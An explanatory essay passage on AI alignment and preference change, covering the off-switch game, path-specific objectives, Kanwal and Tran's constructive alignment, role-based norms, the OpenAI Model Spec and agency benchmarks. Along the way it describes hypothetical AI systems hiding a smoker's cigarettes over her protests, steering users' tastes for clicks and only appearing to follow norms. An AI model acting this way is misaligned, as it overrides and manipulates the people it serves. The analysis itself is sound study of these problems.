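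Because the machine is unsure of the goal, it can gain by letting her correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in 2017 with a game in which a person can switch the machine off. Suppose the machine is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If it waits for her decision and she always judges correctly, she stops the bad action and allows the good one, so waiting is worth 6. If she judges wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

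0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring beats acting at once only if e is below 40%. If the machine becomes 95% sure that the action is good, the limit drops to 5%. In this example, the machine defers only while it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

A machine helping the woman who wants to give up smoking has to rely on its model of her for her error rate, or how often she acts against her own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this rate can't be worked out from behaviour alone. A machine that takes her behaviour at face value would fetch her cigarettes, while one that treats every cigarette as a mistake could hide them, ignore her protests and count all this as help. The machine can steer what she does even if it shares her goal, because the reward depends on her actions as well as its own.

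Learning a person's goal can also involve steering her. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues had their car provoke reactions from drivers to find out how they drove or whether they were paying attention. It learned significantly more this way than by watching. Nudging towards a driver's lane to see whether she reacts is a reasonable way to check that she is paying attention, but she might not like being tested.

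### Taking away the reward for changing people

The basic assistance game also assumes that the person's goal stays fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where the machine can change that goal. In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed path-specific objectives for such cases. The designer marks some part of the situation, such as a user's tastes, as "delicate." Training then rewards the system for what its actions achieve, except for effects that come from changing the delicate part. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram, this would keep the path from recommendations to clicks and cut the one that runs through the user's opinions.

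An ordinary system planning ten recommendations ahead for the woman who watches gardening and true-crime videos recommends true crime, because seeing it makes her click on it more. A system with a path-specific objective can also plan ten recommendations ahead, but it plans as though her taste for true crime would stay at its starting level. It therefore predicts only 3 clicks from true crime and 4 from gardening, and recommends gardening.

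The method removes the system's incentive to change her, but the system could still do so by accident. If gardening videos happened to make her miserable, it would have no incentive to cause or avoid that effect. It also gets no credit for introducing her to something she would have come to love. A tutoring program could get no credit for teaching at all, because teaching consists of changing what a pupil understands. The program's designer would presumably leave the pupil's understanding off the list of protected traits, but could reasonably include or omit her interest in mathematics. The designer also still has to model the user in some detail, because the calculation needs an estimate of how her tastes would have developed without the system's influence.

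### Putting preference change inside the controlled system

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take the opposite approach. They argue that people's preferences form partly through using technology, so no system can leave them alone, and that alignment should become a problem of controlling how preferences change. At each step, their model tracks the state of the world, x, the person's preferences, θ, and her beliefs, b:

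p(x′, θ′, b′ | x, θ, b, a, m)

Here a is what the AI system does, and m is how its designers have arranged the interaction, such as the way it presents options. The preferences have layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. The system tries to improve the person's estimated well-being over the whole period, subject to five constraints:

| Constraint | What the system must do |
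|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Keep conflict between the layers of preference low |
| Reflective endorsement | Avoid outcomes she would regret at the end |
| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences close to where they would have been under a baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Avoid making her factual errors worse |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants |

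Tracking beliefs separately improves on the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared, none of which could treat Bob's conspiracy videos differently from Diana's exercise. Under Kanwal and Tran's constraints, the system could not steer Bob towards the videos if the conspiracy theories were false, however pleased he would be afterwards, but it could still encourage Diana to exercise.

The limit on influence needs more work. It adds up, over every step, the distance between the person's expected preferences with the system and those under the baseline. Suppose a music app permanently raises a listener's taste for jazz by 0.1, the distance is counted each week, and the total may not exceed 1. The app reaches the limit in ten weeks, even though her taste has not changed since the first. To stay within the limit after that, it would have to return her taste to the baseline. Kanwal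 and Tran also cap the distance at each step and describe this as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits how far she can ever be from the baseline. The baseline is again a choice, and they suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for an educational system.

The scheme also makes the person a plant again, meaning a system to be controlled. Since well-being includes getting what one wants, a system can still raise its score by changing what a person wants, within the scheme's limits. Kanwal and Tran describe someone who works to support her family but finds that the work is harming them. They want the system to help her revise her work goals, but their measure of coherence counts only the conflict between her goals. Making her care less about her family would also reduce that conflict, and the limit on influence restricts such a change but doesn't rule it out.

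Kanwal and Tran present this as a sketch and leave the measures, limits and baseline open. They are probably right that a widely used system can't avoid influencing what people want, but that doesn't mean the system should manage that influence itself. A regulator could instead treat the AI system as the thing to control, and limit its effects on people without giving the system a target for their values.

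### Rules for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are the wrong target. They proposed that an AI system should meet standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects would agree on. A pharmacist, for example, checks the prescription, explains the side effects and refuses some requests, rather than working out what each customer wants most and supplying it. She must not mislead customers, even if they would end up happier for it.

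Pharmacists have had a long time to work out their rules, but people have had little time to settle the duties of a program that may be a tutor, a search engine and a confidant in the same conversation, and those it affects may not agree on them. Norms also permit a good deal of steering, since part of a teacher's job is to change pupils' minds. A company that trains a system to follow norms usually still has to score its behaviour, so the system can score well by only appearing to follow them.

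OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, takes a related approach in practice. The October 29, 2026 version names human agency as one of five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. These models therefore have to predict what people would want.

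The Spec limits what a model may do with such a prediction. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which a user is about to send an angry email. The model can point out that she might regret it, but it should not treat its forecast of her eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made." This is a good rule for the smoker too, because an assistant could remind her that she wanted to stop but could not act as though she had agreed to lose her cigarettes. But it doesn't cover how hard the assistant may try to persuade someone. A model that is good at predicting people could follow the rule and still word its warning about the email so that almost everyone deletes the draft.

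Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks many of the new examples in the Spec have such obvious answers that they won't teach a model what to do in hard cases. There is also little evidence yet about whether training can instil the value. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's current models don't fully reflect the new Spec and that the company is exploring new training methods. Users' approval would again be a poor guide, since someone who wants to send an angry email may well give a thumbs-down to an assistant that questions it.

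### Measuring whether assistants support agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well AI assistants support users' agency. It covers six behaviours, including asking clarifying questions, encouraging learning and avoiding manipulation of the user's values. Language models simulate the users and grade the replies. The benchmark paper reports low to moderate support for agency among the assistants of the time. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a single score for agency can hide a serious weakness. Greater capability and more training to follow instructions did not consistently improve the results.

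A newer test, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026), found a similar weakness. Models scored relatively low on user agency and cognition, and an assistant could complete a task while taking over thinking that the user needed to do herself. Every model failed one criterion, on intruding into the user's planning. The researchers warn that the grading needs checking before anyone blames the models for this, which is sensible because a criterion that every model fails may be too strict. They also tested the models without the learning modes that some companies offer in their products.

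Grading an assistant's replies can show whether it behaves in ways that should support people, but not whether people become more capable. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes establishing a baseline and following users over time to see whether they can still do things without the assistant, whether they try to do things themselves less often, and whether they become distressed when it is unavailable.

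Suppose a pupil can solve 30% of problems alone at the start of term. If a program gives her the answer whenever she is stuck, she might finish 95% of her homework but still solve only 30% of problems alone at the end of term. With a program that gives hints instead, she might finish 70% of her homework and solve 45% of problems alone. A company that judged the programs by finished homework would choose the first one. But if similar pupils without a program also reach 45%, the hints have added nothing, and the program that gave her the answers has held her back.
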